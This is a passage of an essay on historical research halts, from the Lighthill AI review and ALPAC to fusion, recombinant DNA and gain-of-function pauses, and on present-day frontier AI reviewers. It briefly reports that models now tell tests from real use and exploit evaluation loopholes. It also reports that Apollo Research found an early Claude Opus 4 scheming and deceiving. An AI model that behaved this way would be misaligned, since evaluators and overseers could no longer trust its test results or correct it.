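| Prospects are bad for translation programs versatile enough to be commercially valuable | 1976: the European Commission began using Systran | Wrong |
| Speech recognition works only with very small vocabularies, and the money spent on ordinary speech was wasted | June 1997: Dragon Systems released a dictation program for continuous speech | Wrong |
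| AI will split, and the bridge work will lose prestige and then funding | July 1997: the twenty-five years ended with AI still a recognised field | Mostly wrong |

Lighthill's judgement about general systems mattered most to the SRC, and he was right by a margin of about two decades. The first systems that could reasonably be called general were the large language models of the early 2020s. The scientists who wrote to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s were badly wrong. Lighthill was reporting what he took to be the consensus among people who had studied the work, so they share the credit.

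Lighthill gave no date for his prediction about chess, but two of his critics, McCarthy and Michie, bet on one. The chess master David Levy, whose name is also on Lighthill's list, had bet them that no program would beat him in a match by 1978, and he won. McCarthy also wrote in his review that master-level play would need more than improvements to existing search methods. He expected that programs would have to recognise the patterns that good players see. Deep Blue won mainly by searching an enormous number of positions and scoring them with a formula that experts had helped to tune, which is close to Lighthill's account of how such programs worked. Both Lighthill and McCarthy had underestimated how far this method could go.

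Lighthill was partly right about translation. Lam found Systran good enough to convey the meaning of official documents, although it once translated "satellite channel" as "Manche de satellite", as if the channel were a stretch of sea. But Systran relied on large dictionaries and owed little to AI, so its success did not vindicate the research Lighthill criticised.

Speech recognition is clearer evidence against Lighthill. In 1990 Lam still thought Lighthill's judgement held, because no product for continuous speech had reached the market. In 1997 Dragon Systems released one that learned from each user's voice and had a vocabulary of many thousands of words. James Baker, a founder of the company, had worked on the problem as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon during ARPA's speech programme in the 1970s. Lighthill was writing about money that funders had already spent by 1972, but anyone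 who took his advice as a reason to stop would have stopped just before some of the most useful work.

The forecast of a split is the hardest to score. Researchers in vision, speech and robotics did form separate communities, and the commercial successes of the 1980s were narrow programs such as XCON, which helped the computer maker DEC configure its machines. But the international AI conference met as usual in August 1997, and after 2012 neural networks brought vision, speech and translation closer together than they had been in Lighthill's day. Michie had already declared the forecast a failure in 1990. A forecast made to a funder can also bring about what it predicts. Lam dismissed this possibility because AI research had continued all over the world. Michie answered that this was no comfort to British researchers. Lam's argument is still sound for scoring the forecasts, since most of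 the events in the table happened abroad.

Lighthill's mistakes about particular applications came from his conclusion that programs succeed only when people build a great deal of human knowledge into them. That was a fair summary of the evidence in 1972, and it fitted XCON, but it failed as machines became better at learning from data. Lighthill thought neural networks might help to explain the brain but, as Lam observed, he did not foresee that computer scientists would use them for their own purposes.

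### The cost of a mistaken review

A funder that wrongly stops a line of research loses whatever the work would have produced. Michie's department alone produced nearly eighty technical papers, books and theses between 1968 and 1973, which gives an idea of how much research was at stake, though not of its value. The SRC would also have waited a long time for any practical return, since most of the successes in the table took more than twenty years. But people could discover the mistake, because laboratories elsewhere carried on and eventually built what Lighthill had doubted.

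Lighthill's errors about applications were all underestimates. That bias stops useful work when the reviewer advises on research spending, but in a safety review it would let dangerous work continue, because the system would look too weak to do damage. The resulting harm may be irreversible. The enthusiasts who wrote to Lighthill had the opposite bias, and a safety reviewer who believed them might have asked for a halt in 1972, about fifty years before there was a general system to worry about.

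Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a reviewer flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 20 per cent of the safe ones. The reviewer then flags 40 dangerous models and 190 safe ones, so about five in six flagged models are safe. A government might still do well to halt the release of every flagged model. If releasing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as needlessly delaying a safe one, the halts prevent 800 units of harm and cause 190. They would do more harm than good only if a dangerous release were less than 4.75 times as bad as a needless delay. The reviewer would also clear 10 dangerous models, so passing the review would not guarantee that a model is safe.

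These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real error rates. But they suggest that a reviewer can be wrong most of the time and still be worth obeying, provided that a halt does little harm compared with a disaster. A delay of a few months that a second review can end does much less harm than closing a laboratory.

### Today's reviewers

The International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, is the closest thing to an official scientific verdict on frontier AI. For *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member of the advisory panel. The nations include China but not the United States, although many contributors work at American institutions. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of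 neural networks, chairs the report.

His writing team had full discretion over the text, so, like Lighthill, they did not have to negotiate it with the people who had asked for it. But the report summarises existing research and makes no specific policy recommendations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed a draft (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and the writers decided which of their comments to accept.

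Bengio is much blunter when he speaks for himself. In September he told the UN Security Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and "offer no convincing technical solutions", according to the text he published, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. The speech is closer to Lighthill's "highly personal view" than anything in the report. It carries only Bengio's authority, and no government has undertaken to act on it.

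The United Nations has its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its forty members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July, warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities and that governments waiting for clear evidence may miss their chance to act. Governments discussed the findings in Geneva a few days later, and the panel's next report will inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027. Bengio also helped present the panel's report, so its agreement with the *International AI Safety Report* is not fully independent confirmation.

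Some governments want a body that can do more than publish reports. In September, twenty countries and the EU asked the United Nations for a watchdog with the power to verify compliance, according to *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026). The United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, did not join the request.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models itself, which gives it evidence that a panel reading published research cannot get. But its access depends on the goodwill of both the companies and the US government. According to *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026), a digest that relies on press reports, the US government had asked American laboratories to withhold new models from the institute and dropped the request only in October.

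The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which tests models under voluntary agreements. The US government has shown that it can delay a release without a formal power to forbid one. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. The public release followed on 9 July. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models because it was worried about their hacking abilities. Both interventions affected who could use a model, and neither is known to have slowed any company's training.

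Outsiders may find it hard to judge such decisions. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by August the White House had a framework for evaluating frontier models but did not publish it. The SRC at least published Lighthill's reasons, though only after Edinburgh had lost its robot project.

Private evaluators such as METR examine models when a developer lets them. Developers also review themselves, with far better access than anyone else. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Most of these commitments are voluntary.

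| Reviewer | Who appoints it | Access | May it recommend a halt? | Must anyone respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthill, 1972 | The SRC's chairman | Publications, letters, conversations and visits | Yes, though he gave no detailed recommendations | No, but the SRC controlled the grants |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments and international bodies nominate advisers; the chair leads the writers | Existing research and comments on drafts | No; it makes no specific policy recommendations | No |
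| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Models that developers share | It can warn ministers | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US government | Models that developers share | It can advise officials | No general duty, though companies have complied with government requests |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly | Published evidence and consultations | No; its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it | No; governments discuss its findings |
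| Private evaluators | Usually by agreement with the developer | Whatever the developer permits | Yes | No |
| Companies' own reviews | The company | Potentially complete | Yes | Only under the company's own rules, or where a law requires it |

The EU's expert panel has a more direct route to action than any present-day reviewer in the table, because its alerts can lead to a formal evaluation by the European Commission.

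Reviewers may also learn less from access than they used to. Lighthill had no reason to suspect that the Edinburgh robot would behave differently because he was watching, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

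In 2025 Apollo Research, a private evaluator in London, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company.

Anthropic published the advice in May 2025, in the technical document that accompanied the finished model. The company said the early version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions and that later training had largely fixed this. Anthropic concluded from its own tests that the final version was no more worrying in this respect than comparable models, and released it.

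Anthropic and Apollo were judging different versions of the model, so Anthropic did not simply overrule Apollo. Anthropic also deserves credit for publishing criticism it could have kept private. But it alone decided that the repair was good enough, and it did not need Apollo's agreement. Unlike the international panels, Apollo was free to recommend a halt, but its recommendation was not binding.

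### Insiders and outsiders

Michie blamed the trouble in 1972 on the British habit of consulting outsiders. Lam had written of asking "an expert", and Michie said that in Britain this meant an expert in some other field. He contrasted Lighthill with the American committee that had reviewed machine translation in 1966. Its chairman, J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, knew the technology well, so researchers could be confident that the committee had not reached its adverse verdict lightly, whether or not the verdict was right. Michie also argued that people without first-hand knowledge classify things by surface resemblance, like someone who groups bats with birds because both fly.

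A contributor whose reply appeared just before Wilks's *AI and Anglo-Saxon Attitudes* in the same 1990 exchange similarly thought that Establishment experts were badly placed to understand work that crosses disciplines, and that the report revealed more about Lighthill's limitations than about AI's. McCarthy suspected physical scientists of taking too practical a view of sciences they found unfamiliar and uncongenial.

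Lam replied that if outsiders cannot judge a field, only insiders can, and insiders are arguing for their own money. He had seen public research programmes evaluated by people who had benefited from them, partly, he wrote, because it was hard to find anyone who had neither taken part nor hoped to. He also noticed that Michie had quoted with approval the view that nobody gives objective scientific advice. Officials still have to act on somebody's advice, and Lam saw no reason to think that grant applicants would be the most objective.

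The record does not settle the argument for either side. Lighthill judged the prospects for general AI better than the insiders who wrote to him, and McCarthy and Michie lost their bet on chess. But the insiders were right that basic work on speech and other hard problems could produce useful results, and Lighthill's lack of experience led him to make a clear mistake about how chess programs worked.

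Insiders may also ask questions that do not occur to an outsider. While Lighthill was considering whether the research deserved public money, people whose work he doubted were already discussing what might happen if it succeeded. In June 1972, the month before the date on his published text, Michie, McCarthy and eight other men from research and industry met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss threats to humanity from machine intelligence.

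Insiders have a much larger conflict of interest in frontier AI than they did in Lighthill's time, because many of them now own shares in the companies whose models they assess. Outsiders also have more trouble learning what they need to know. Lighthill could get most of it from published papers, whereas a reviewer today may need permission to examine the model at all. Scientists such as Bengio, who helped to invent the methods but do not work for a frontier company, come closest to Lam's idea of an inside-outsider, though they still depend on the companies for much of their evidence.

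A government could reduce the problem by choosing the reviewers itself, giving them a legal right of access and barring them from holding shares in the companies they assess. It could also follow the SRC's 1973 example and publish the developer's objections alongside the reviewers' verdict, preferably before anyone acts on it. Readers of the SRC's symposium who knew the subject could see that Lighthill had misunderstood chess programs, and any reader could see that Michie had a laboratory to defend.

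## Other research that experts or officials asked to stop

A government can choose its reviewers carefully and publish the replies, and still nobody may act on the verdict. The Lighthill report is a poor guide to how often that happens, because people remember it for the cuts that followed. Suppose funders receive 100 hostile reviews and cut the research after 10 of them. If historians write about 9 of those 10 but only 3 of the other 90, a reader will come across 12 hostile reviews and may conclude that cuts follow 75% of them, when the true rate is 10%.

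A committee of the National Academy of Sciences advised against ARPA's speech programme, but Roberts funded it anyway. Popular accounts of the AI winter seldom mention the committee's advice. Lighthill's earlier attack on fusion research is also little known. A cut followed it, but the government changed course within six years.

Other famous halts can't be used to estimate how often requests to stop research succeed, because people remember the requests that succeeded. But the halts differ in who funded the research and in whether reviewers found failure or danger, so comparing them can show which conditions they had in common.

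### Machine translation

In the 1950s the US government began funding research on computer translation, largely because it wanted to read Soviet science. By 1964 the main sponsors, the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, wanted advice on whether to continue. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by J. R. Pierce. Two of its seven members, David Hays of the RAND Corporation and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, had worked on machine translation.

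ALPAC reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation. It found no shortage of human translators and no prospect of useful machine translation in the near future. By its count, federal agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation in roughly a decade.

The committee still wanted the government to support better ways of judging translations, tools to help human translators, and basic research in computational linguistics, the study of language by computer. Pierce suggested that four or five centres could reasonably spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on the basic research, which was more than the agencies had been spending on machine translation. The agencies acted on the committee's criticism much more readily than on Pierce's suggestion.

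Federal support for machine translation shrank drastically over the next few years. There seems to be no total for the following decade to compare with the $20 million, so the size of the fall is uncertain. A few projects, including those at Wayne State University and the University of Texas, lasted into the 1970s, but DARPA did not start a large research programme on machine translation until the early 1990s. The agencies just stopped renewing contracts. Nobody had declared a halt, so the cutback had no legal force, defined scope or end date.

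ALPAC was not the only cause of the cuts. The CIA had stopped funding the largest project, at Georgetown University, in 1963, before the committee existed. As in Britain, a review gave funders a general reason for cuts that one of them had already begun.

### British fusion research

In 1966 the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Britain's public nuclear research, appointed a working party to review its work on nuclear fusion power, most of which took place at the Culham Laboratory near Oxford. Lighthill joined the review and wrote his minority report with F. E. Jones, an electronics executive.

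On 26 July 1967 Anthony Wedgwood Benn, the Minister of Technology, told Parliament that he had accepted the Authority's advice to cut fusion research by about 10 per cent a year for five years. Annual spending of £4 million would fall by nearly half, according to Hansard (1967), the official record of debates. Benn praised the scientists at Culham but argued that fusion had proved much harder than anyone expected, while ordinary nuclear power was progressing rapidly. He had particular hopes for the fast breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. In November he refused to reconsider, saying that early hopes for a practicable fusion reactor "were not realised" (Hansard, 1967).

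Lighthill's part in the decision is hard to measure, because the government kept the working party's report secret. One member of Parliament asked Benn to confirm that the report had recommended closing Culham altogether, and Benn avoided the question. The following March his junior minister, Jeremy Bray, said that a "powerful body of opinion" had favoured closure, but would not say whose (Hansard, 1968). Lighthill and Jones may have shared that opinion. If so, they did not get the closure they wanted, though they may have made a cut of half look moderate.

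The cut began on schedule. Culham's professional fusion staff fell from 260 in July 1967 to 245 at the end of February 1968, a rate of about 10 per cent a year. Airey Neave, whose constituency included many of the staff, said that the ministry meant to reach 132 by 1972. Some of the later reduction would have been only a change of employer, because about thirty people who studied ultraviolet light from the sun and stars were due to transfer to the Science Research Council. The Authority's actual spending each year up to 1972 is harder to establish, so the claim that Culham's budget halved is a better description of the plan than of the known result.

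Neave made some of the same complaints that Michie later made about the AI review. He said the working party had visited Culham for only one day and had not consulted the staff. He also objected that Britain's share of the world's fusion research would fall from 10 per cent to 5 per cent while other countries were spending more.

A result from one of those countries, the Soviet Union, soon changed official opinion. In 1969 Culham scientists travelled to Moscow to check measurements from a tokamak there, a machine that holds hot gas in a ring with magnetic fields. They confirmed temperatures above 10 million degrees, far better than any earlier experiment, according to UKAEA's *Our history*, and most of Culham's research moved to tokamaks from the early 1970s.

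Benn had also promised in 1967 that the Authority would re-examine the decision within five years, and it did. In 1972 a panel under the physicist Harrie Massey found that fusion research had made rapid progress since 1966, and recommended spending somewhat more. The government agreed on 22 March 1973, about a month after the Edinburgh robot project lost its support (Hansard, 1973). The new programme would cost an estimated £17 million over three years, and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, would pay part of it (Hansard, 1974). British prices had risen by about half since 1967, so each year's spending of about £5.7 million was worth roughly £3.8 million in 1967 money, close to the budget that Benn had cut.

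A funder that stops one line of research because another looks better has to judge both correctly. Fusion's doubters were right that it was a long way from producing cheap electricity. But the fast breeder reactor also disappointed, and Britain closed its last one in 1994 without having built a commercial version.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result. Some worried that they might create a dangerous microbe by accident. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other scientists, several of whom used the technique, published a letter on behalf of a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.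 They argued that nobody knew how large the risk was and that researchers should find out before going further, though they did not claim that anyone had been harmed.

The letter had no legal force, but scientists appear to have followed it almost everywhere. The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead with safety measures matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, but that a few should still not be done. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines, which scientists had to follow to receive its grants.

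Several things made the request easy to obey. It did not affect most of molecular biology. Few laboratories could do the work, and all of them were asked to wait, so a scientist who complied did not expect to lose a discovery to one who carried on. Public bodies paid for most of the research, and a researcher who ignored the letter risked annoying the colleagues who judged grant applications. Little money was at stake yet. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the technique, opened in April 1976, more than a year after Asilomar.

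Commercial competition soon tested the NIH guidelines that replaced the moratorium. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to copy the insulin gene, used a type of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it as safe. The guidelines did not bind privately funded companies. Congress considered several bills to extend them to industry and passed none, though many companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

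The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than Congress in regulating recombinant DNA research. In July 1976 it asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments while a panel of residents studied them. The universities waited about seven months, until the city passed an ordinance that applied the NIH guidelines, with some additions, to everyone doing this research in the city.

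### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In 2011 the public learned that two teams had made a bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 thirty-nine flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, but it lasted about a year.

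On 17 October 2014, the American government imposed its own pause on gain-of-function research after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. Staff had been exposed to live anthrax, and others had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. The accidents did not involve gain-of-function research, but they made assurances about laboratory safety harder to trust.

The White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. It asked researchers who already had federal or private funding to stop voluntarily. The pause was binding only as a condition of federal funding. It affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let 10 of them continue as exceptions.

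The pause lasted three years and two months. The government's biosecurity advisers held meetings and commissioned a long study of risks and benefits. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services lifted the pause and introduced a special review for proposals that might create a potential pandemic virus.

In both biological cases, the full safety review came after the halt and led to its end. Asilomar and the American government's advisers each gave scientists terms on which they could resume. The order was reversed with Lighthill and ALPAC, where funders made cuts after the reviews. A country that wanted to pause AI might therefore need a smaller group to act on an early warning, and experts to decide how to restart after a long review.

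The pause was also limited because a funding condition could not apply to research that the federal government did not fund. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In the same order, he told officials to work out how to govern such research when it was not federally funded.

### The cryptography request of 2026

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, recently asked AI companies to stop some research that they were funding themselves. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer that their models were progressing faster than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause that work. One of intelligence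 officials' worries was that China might steal the results.

Accounts differ on how far the companies complied. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two anonymous sources who said that all three had paused. Google had almost completely halted its cryptography research in November, and one source said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had stopped.

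In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography and had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause.

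The statement and the Reuters report could both be accurate. The companies may have stopped looking for new weaknesses but kept testing each model before release to see what it can do, which the statement defends as good practice. They may also have preferred not to announce something a spy agency had asked for in private.

The request had no known legal force. The NSA has since proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see important findings first, but Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The last comparable American attempt to control cryptography, in the 1990s, failed. No one has announced what would end the pause. One source told Reuters that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months because of it.

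Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and a Turing Award winner, objected on 4 December. She welcomes closer work with security agencies and wants researchers to be careful about how they disclose discoveries that threaten systems in use, but she distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, and she argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument with approval in their statement, although both had reportedly paused. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

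Her argument is strong against a permanent halt, since other countries have capable mathematicians and models, but weaker against a short one. If the NSA is right to worry about theft, an adversary could steal unfinished work from an American laboratory and reach the same result sooner than it would alone. A few months' delay would also give banks and governments more time to change their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish changing their own until the first half of 2027.

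No law backed the request, but the companies may have had other reasons to obey it. Sam Altman said on a podcast that encryption was a special case because of the government's strong interest in it, and that the government was right to decide how such work happens. The government expects to bear much of the harm itself if someone breaks its codes, so it has a self-interested reason to act, which funders often lack when the danger falls on strangers. The companies probably gave up little revenue, because they sell general-purpose models, not attacks on encryption. They also need the government's goodwill in other matters.

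OpenAI had already complied with the White House's June request to limit the preview of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the request the first of its kind before a launch. VandeHei adds that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He does not name the models, so it is hard to check how much this affected their developers. If he is right, the American government has more practical power over frontier AI than its laws suggest.

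### What the halts had in common

| Case | Payer | Reviewer | Finding | Instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1966 | US government agencies | National Academy committee, including two people from the field | Poor value and no useful product in prospect | Agencies stopped renewing contracts | Most American research ended; large-scale support returned in the 1990s |
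| British fusion, 1967 | Atomic Energy Authority | Working party that included Lighthill | Too far from cheap power | Five-year plan to cut spending by nearly half | Staff numbers began to fall; the government changed course in 1973 |
| British AI, 1972–73 | Science Research Council | Lighthill | Robot building had failed as a bridge | Refusal to fund category B | Edinburgh lost its robot project; no major programme until the early 1980s |
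| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Mostly public funders | Scientists in the field | Unknown risk of serious harm | Voluntary moratorium | Held for seven months; safety rules replaced it |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | US government | Officials, then biosecurity advisers | Possible risk of a pandemic | Pause in federal funding | Lasted 38 months, with exceptions; case-by-case review replaced it |
| AI cryptography, 2026 | AI companies | The companies' researchers and the NSA | Possible threat to encryption | Government request | Companies reportedly paused; no announced end |

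Each case had a narrow target. ALPAC's sponsors gave up on machine translation but not on computing, the SRC spared two of Lighthill's three categories, and the biologists named particular experiments. A narrow request is easier to obey, and violations are easier to spot. Each case also required agreement from only a few people or organizations. A single public body controlled most of the money in the two British cases, and a few government agencies controlled most of it for machine translation. In 1974 the scientists who could do the experiments largely knew one another, and in 2026 the NSA needed to persuade only three companies.

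None of the people who stopped had to give up their main source of income. The only exceptions were the staff of a laboratory that lost its grant, who were not asked for their consent. This is probably the most important difference from a general slowdown of frontier AI. The NSA asked Anthropic to give up one line of research, but a government that asked it to stop training better models would be asking it to risk the business that pays for the rest of its work.

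The type of finding affected how work restarted more than whether it stopped. The people who called the two biological halts meant them to be temporary and wanted rules that would let work resume. Fusion had a date for reconsideration, and its funding recovered soon after that date. ALPAC's sponsors and the SRC set no such date, and the fields they funded waited much longer for another large programme. The Soviet results would have helped fusion anyway, but the promised review gave officials a chance to act on them without admitting that the original cut had been a mistake.

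These cases are too few, and too selectively remembered, to yield a probability. Even if six cases had been drawn at random and all had ended in a halt, the true rate could still be as low as 60 per cent, since that rate would produce six out of six about one time in twenty. The only evidence on privately funded work is the cryptography request, which three companies reportedly obeyed, and the 2023 pause letter, which no leading company obeyed. The request was narrow and came from a powerful government agency, while the letter was broad and came from people who controlled neither the companies' money nor their legal position. That difference fits the older cases, but two examples could fit many other explanations.

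Historians notice public cuts and forget the reviews that funders ignored, which can make halts look more common than they were. Secrecy may have the opposite effect, because historians cannot count a halt that a company and an intelligence agency agreed to keep quiet. The cryptography pause apparently went on for weeks before the press reported it. A useful forecast for frontier AI would need a list of the requests that the American government has made to AI companies, including those the companies refused, and only the government and the companies could supply it.

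## Whether halted work ends, changes its name or moves

Even a complete list of halts would leave out what happened to the work afterwards. Researchers who lose funding or permission may drop a subject, describe it differently or take it somewhere else. British AI researchers did some of each after 1973.

### New names for old research

Longuet-Higgins had already proposed a new name, "cognitive science", in his reply to Lighthill, and Edinburgh eventually adopted it. According to Williams and colleagues, he had founded a School of Epistemics there in 1969 for people who wanted to build formal models of perception, thought and language. The school survived his move to Sussex. Howe recalls that the AI department lent it staff and student funding for a doctoral programme, and in 1985 it became the Centre for Cognitive Science. The new name fit Longuet-Higgins's interests, since he had always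 cared more about human thought than about useful machines. It also placed his research in category C, which the SRC was still willing to support.

Michie had less success with the same approach. He later wrote that his group had presented Freddy as manufacturing technology to save it. A robot that assembles toys could plausibly count as advanced automation, but the SRC ended its support. Michie had been telling the SRC since the 1960s that he wanted to connect automation with the study of the brain, which may have made the new description hard to believe.

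When British officials began to fund AI on a large scale again in the 1980s, they called it "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", or IKBS. Luke Georghiou of the University of Manchester, who helped to evaluate the programme, wrote in 2018 that leading AI academics had invented the term, partly to avoid the taint of Lighthill's review. Michie blamed the name on officials and their advisers from outside AI. Howe gives a more innocent explanation for the similar term "knowledge-based systems", which he says described work combining AI with computer science and engineering. By Georghiou's account, IKBS included very familiar subjects, among them computer vision, natural language, logic programming and even speech, which Lighthill had thought a waste of money.

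The new name also restricted what researchers could do. Michie argued that planning could pass as operations research and logic programming needed no mention of AI, but machine learning was hard to fit into IKBS without openly rejecting Lighthill's view. He had an interest in arguing this, because he was promoting programs that learned rules from experts' recorded decisions. If he was right, relabelling saved the parts of AI that resembled some respectable subject but neglected machine learning, which later mattered most.

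### Where the researchers went

Michie wrote that most of the scientists who lost their places found new ones overseas. Nobody seems to have counted them, but some can be traced. Harry Barrow, a psychologist on the Freddy team, went to SRI in California. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had worked at Edinburgh on automatic proofs about computer programs, left for California in the same period, although both were Americans and might have gone home anyway. Robert Kowalski, whose work on logic contributed to Prolog, stayed in Britain, moving to Imperial College London.

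The most important departure was probably Geoffrey Hinton's. After his Edinburgh thesis he was a visiting scholar at UC San Diego from 1978 to 1980, and he returned there in 1982 after a period in Britain. He belonged to a group that modelled learning and memory with networks of simple units inspired by neurons. Hinton had trouble finding money for such work in Britain, but the Lighthill report is not a simple explanation, because Lighthill had approved of computer models of the brain. The report may have hurt the reputation of the whole field, as Lam thought, or British funders may just have shared the low opinion of neural networks that was common everywhere. Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked the American military's role in funding AI.

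Michie stayed in Scotland. In 1983 he co-founded the Turing Institute, a research company in Glasgow. The institute improved the efficiency of a nuclear power plant with a program that had learned its own rules. The American manufacturer Westinghouse then gave the institute research money, which it used to start a robot project called Freddy 3. The robot that the SRC had stopped funding therefore had a successor in another city, with a private sponsor. The institute closed in 1994 because of financial trouble.

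In the United States, speech research changed sponsors more than it changed countries. IBM continued its own work after DARPA ended Speech Understanding Research. James and Janet Baker had joined IBM from Carnegie Mellon in 1975, and the National Research Council reports that their system there took about an hour to decode one sentence from a 1,000-word vocabulary. They left in 1979 for a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which gave up on speech less than three years later. The Bakers then founded Dragon Systems, which survived on custom projects and government contracts until it had a continuous-speech product to sell.

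### How the money came back

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that could reason with stored knowledge. A British delegation had visited Japan in October 1981 to explore working together, and concluded that Britain should start its own programme. Howe writes that Edinburgh Prolog strongly influenced the Japanese project. British research that had continued on little money thus helped shape the foreign programme that alarmed Britain into funding more.

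Sparck Jones (1984) writes in *Proposals for R&D in Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems (IKBS)* that a subcommittee of the Science and Engineering Research Council, the SRC's successor, made the first British proposals in May 1982. In September a government committee under John Alvey of British Telecom proposed a larger version. That month the council also held a review meeting on IKBS and accepted its findings, which became the AI part of the new programme, according to *Lighthill 1973 Report*, an overview published with the online copy of the symposium.

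A 1982 assessment called Lighthill's report "right for its day", which spared officials from having to disown it. Lighthill approved of the Alvey programme, which was consistent with his earlier views because Alvey made university researchers work with companies, and he had always wanted research to have close contact with its users.

The Alvey programme began in 1983 with £350 million, which Georghiou put at roughly £940 million in 2018 prices. AI was only one part of it, alongside microelectronics, software engineering and the design of easier-to-use systems. Edinburgh received five years of major funding for a project on real-time recognition of continuous speech.

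The American response to Japan was larger. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing programme and committed $1 billion to it over ten years. Its main projects were a vehicle that could drive itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval air battles. By the National Research Council's figures, DARPA spent about $78 million on AI in 1984, compared with the $11.3 million in Skinner's two budget lines for 1976. That is nearly four times as much after inflation, although the later figure includes applied work that the earlier one left out. The restored funding was tied to military goals, so researchers who wanted to study intelligence for its own sake did not regain the freedom they had in the 1960s.

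Fear of a competitor had ended the shortage in both countries. No later review had to refute Lighthill first.

### What the lost decade cost

Britain's main loss was people, and it spent part of the 1980s rebuilding a workforce that it might have kept. The consultant Erik Arnold carried out an official evaluation of Alvey's AI work. According to the summary in *Contemporary Cybernetics* (1989), he found that very few British scientists, and probably only one university department, could do the research when Japan announced its plans. He judged that Alvey had been very successful in reviving the field. An official reviewer whom Lam quotes estimated that Alvey had added 150 or 200 professional staff to academic AI.

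More scientists might not have given Britain an AI industry, though. Georghiou's evaluation found that few British firms were willing or able to exploit Alvey's results. One project stalled because its contract required British hardware, which one person considered far worse than the alternative. The leading British participants, GEC and Plessey, were losing ground throughout the programme. Since British companies struggled to use good research in 1988, they would probably have struggled to use it a decade earlier.

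The effect on the world was almost certainly smaller. Michie said in 1973 that the United States was supporting AI on at least twenty times the British scale. At that ratio, Britain supplied at most a twenty-first of the two countries' combined effort. Losing all British work for ten years would have removed nearly six months of that effort (10 ÷ 21 years), and losing half would have removed nearly three months. Michie would object that money is a poor measure, since he thought Britain did a substantial share of the world's best work. If that share was a fifth, the loss rises to two years if all British work stopped and one year if half of it did.

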